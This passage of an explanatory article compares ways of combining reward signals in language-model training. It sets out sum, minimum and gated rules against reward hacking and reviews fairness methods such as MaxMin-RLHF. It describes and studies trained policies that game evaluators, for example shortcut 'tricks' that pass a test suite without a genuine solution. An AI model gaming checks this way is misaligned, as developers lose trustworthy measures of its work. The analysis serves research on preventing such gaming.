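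The paper's main theorem doesn't predict these failures. It covers *symmetric* rules, which treat the two rewards interchangeably, in a model with two useful kinds of response. A shortcut always earns the easy reward and also earns the correctness reward with probability $\eta$. A real attempt earns both with probability $\eta$, and otherwise has a chance $\rho$ of earning the correctness reward alone. If $f(1,0)$ is the combined score for one success and $f(0,0)$ the score for none, the shortcut's expected advantage is

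$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr].$$

The sum rewards a single success, so this expression is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, and Li and colleagues prove that idealised GRPO training then always ends at the shortcut. The minimum is also symmetric, but it gives no reward for a single success, so the expression is zero and the proof doesn't apply. In this model, the minimum rewards both kinds of response with the same probability, $\eta$, so it removes the incentive to make a real attempt as well as the incentive to take the shortcut.

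### A veto for one trusted evaluator

The gated rule gives one reward, the *anchor*, priority over the others. If $R_a$ is the anchor, $R_b$ the other reward and $\lambda>0$ a weight, the combined score is

$$R_a\,\frac{1+\lambda R_b}{1+\lambda}.$$

With correctness as the anchor and $\lambda=1$, the rule differs from the minimum in only one outcome.

| Outcome | Sum (halved) | Minimum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
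| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Giving long correct solutions half the reward was enough to prevent the collapse. Pass@4 reached 0.453 and 0.581, close to the results for correctness alone, and responses were 33% and 44% shorter. With the reward for negative answers, the gated rule reached 0.494 and 0.632. The exact weight had little effect. In the smaller model's brevity runs, accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as $\lambda$ went from 0.25 to 4.

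The gated rule in effect lets correctness, but not brevity, veto a response, so developers need to know which evaluator should have the veto. Li and colleagues choose it by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that a gameable reward pulls the policy towards behaviour it almost never showed before. In their tests on mathematics and programming, the other reward moved the Qwen models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the procedure always picked correctness. They acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee the reward matches what developers want, and that their method assumes at least one reward has no rare shortcut.

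The gate offers no protection if that assumption fails. If developers in the programming example make the test suite the anchor and again set $\lambda=1$, the honest solution scores 0.60, trick A 0.75 and trick C 0.86, so training selects trick C. Developers turned to the worst case because they didn't know which evaluator to trust, and the gate solves a different problem.

### Evaluators that represent people

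The minimum makes more sense if each evaluator stands for people whose interests count. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to training on human preferences. It argues that a single reward model averages over groups who want different things and so neglects minorities. The method sorts people into groups by alternately assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting each model to the people assigned to it. It then trains the policy, with the usual KL penalty, on whichever group's reward model currently gives the policy the lowest average reward.

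Their first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A group that preferred positive reviews supplied 80% of the simulated preference data, and a group that preferred short ones supplied the other 20%. The policy trained on a single reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were positive and short.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of human raters. A single reward model's accuracy on the second group's preferences fell from 0.70 when the groups were equal in size to 0.42 when the first group was ten times as large. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when it judged by the standards of the first and second groups in each of three pairs.

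| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The second group does 10 to 15 points better under max-min than under a reward model trained on ten-to-one data, and the first group loses nothing. However, Chakraborty and colleagues started from evenly split raters when they fitted the max-min reward models, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the second group gains 8 points in one pair and 2 or 3 in the others. With only 50 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

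*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, published a few months later, does without separate reward models. It trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, as DPO does, and minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. The prompt names the group, so the policy can answer each group differently. In the main experiment, Gemma-2B learned to predict survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred response in each pair was the most popular answer in that country, and the rejected response was another option chosen at random.

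Over five random seeds, the method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries by giving more weight to the two countries that the model predicted worst before this training. The paper reports little advantage when groups have equal amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. Because the objective may be too conservative, the paper also offers a version that balances worst-group performance against average performance.

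### Successors since 2025

Later work has tried to reduce the computation these methods need and to set better targets. *MPO* (2025) notes that competing objectives make training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the minimum while the model writes its response instead of during training. The method solves a convex problem to find the worst-case weights on the objectives, then uses a formula to get the best policy for those weights. With up to ten objectives, it had better worst-case rewards than the alternatives tested.

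*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared ways of combining countries' scores, again with a Gemma model and survey questions. In one task, the model ranked the possible answers by how popular it expected them to be. Srewa and colleagues trained it with three reward formulas and measured how well its rankings matched each country's. The table gives the worst-served country's average on one of these measures, the Borda score, where higher is better.

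| Rule for combining countries | Reward 1 (Kendall) | Reward 2 (Borda) | Reward 3 (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Adaptive | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Taking the minimum protected the worst-served country no better than taking the average, and less well than even taking the maximum. The differences are small but have a plausible explanation. Srewa and colleagues took the minimum separately for each question and averaged the results, but judged fairness by each country's average over all questions. The country with the lowest score could change from one question to the next, so training never specifically targeted the country that was worst off overall. They recommend the adaptive rule, which gives more weight to countries with low past scores, but it has no clear advantage on this measure either.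 *APPA* (2026) also adapts the weights and measures fairness by the lowest country average.

A group that is hard to please whatever the policy does can also dominate the worst case, as the unsolvable mazes did. If its average can't exceed 0.3, the objective doesn't reward raising any other group's average above 0.3. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead compare each group's welfare with the most that any single way of responding could give that group. They call the ratio of that maximum to the group's actual welfare its *distortion*, so a distortion of 1 means that the two are equal.

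One method learns a single policy that can respond differently to different groups, even if the groups overlap, and needs only one comparison from each person. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got roughly 93% of its best achievable welfare (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% (1.28) under a method that treats everyone alike. The guarantee is weaker where people in the same group want different things, because comparisons show which response a person prefers but give limited information about how much they care.

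### Fairness and doubt

The fairness methods and the defence against gaming use the same formula, but a low score means something different in each. In a fairness method, a low score from an evaluator that accurately represents a group means that the policy serves that group badly. No further evidence could show that the group is wrong about what it wants, and removing the group because it is hard to please would defeat the method's purpose. Taking the minimum is an ethical choice about whose welfare should come first. In the defence against gaming, developers are unsure which evaluator is right, so a low score may be a mistake. More evidence could show whether it is, and developers could then repair or remove the faulty evaluator.

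The design depends on whether the evaluators represent different groups or may be faulty. Fairness between groups calls for averaging each group's scores across responses before taking the minimum, because what matters to a group is how well the policy serves it overall. If evaluators may fail on different responses, the minimum should be taken on each response, although false rejections do the most harm under this design. Information about which group is being served helps the policy give that group what it wants, whereas information about which faulty evaluator will score the response only makes gaming easier.

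A fifth of the raters in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments want brevity, while Li and colleagues treat it as an extra that developers might like to have. Suppose Li and colleagues' two rewards represent two groups of users, one that wants correct answers and one that wants short ones. The smaller model trained on the response-by-response minimum satisfies the first group 12.5% of the time and the second 100% of the time. The gated policy satisfies them 28% and 55% of the time. Even as a fairness method, the response-by-response minimum served the worse-off group less well than the gated policy did.

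A group's interests may be legitimate while the reward model that represents them is inaccurate, especially if the group supplied little data. Training on the minimum can then favour a group that is already well served, because its reward model gives scores that are too low, and neglect a group whose reward model the policy has learned to exploit. Developers who use the minimum for fairness still have to check each reward model against the people it represents.
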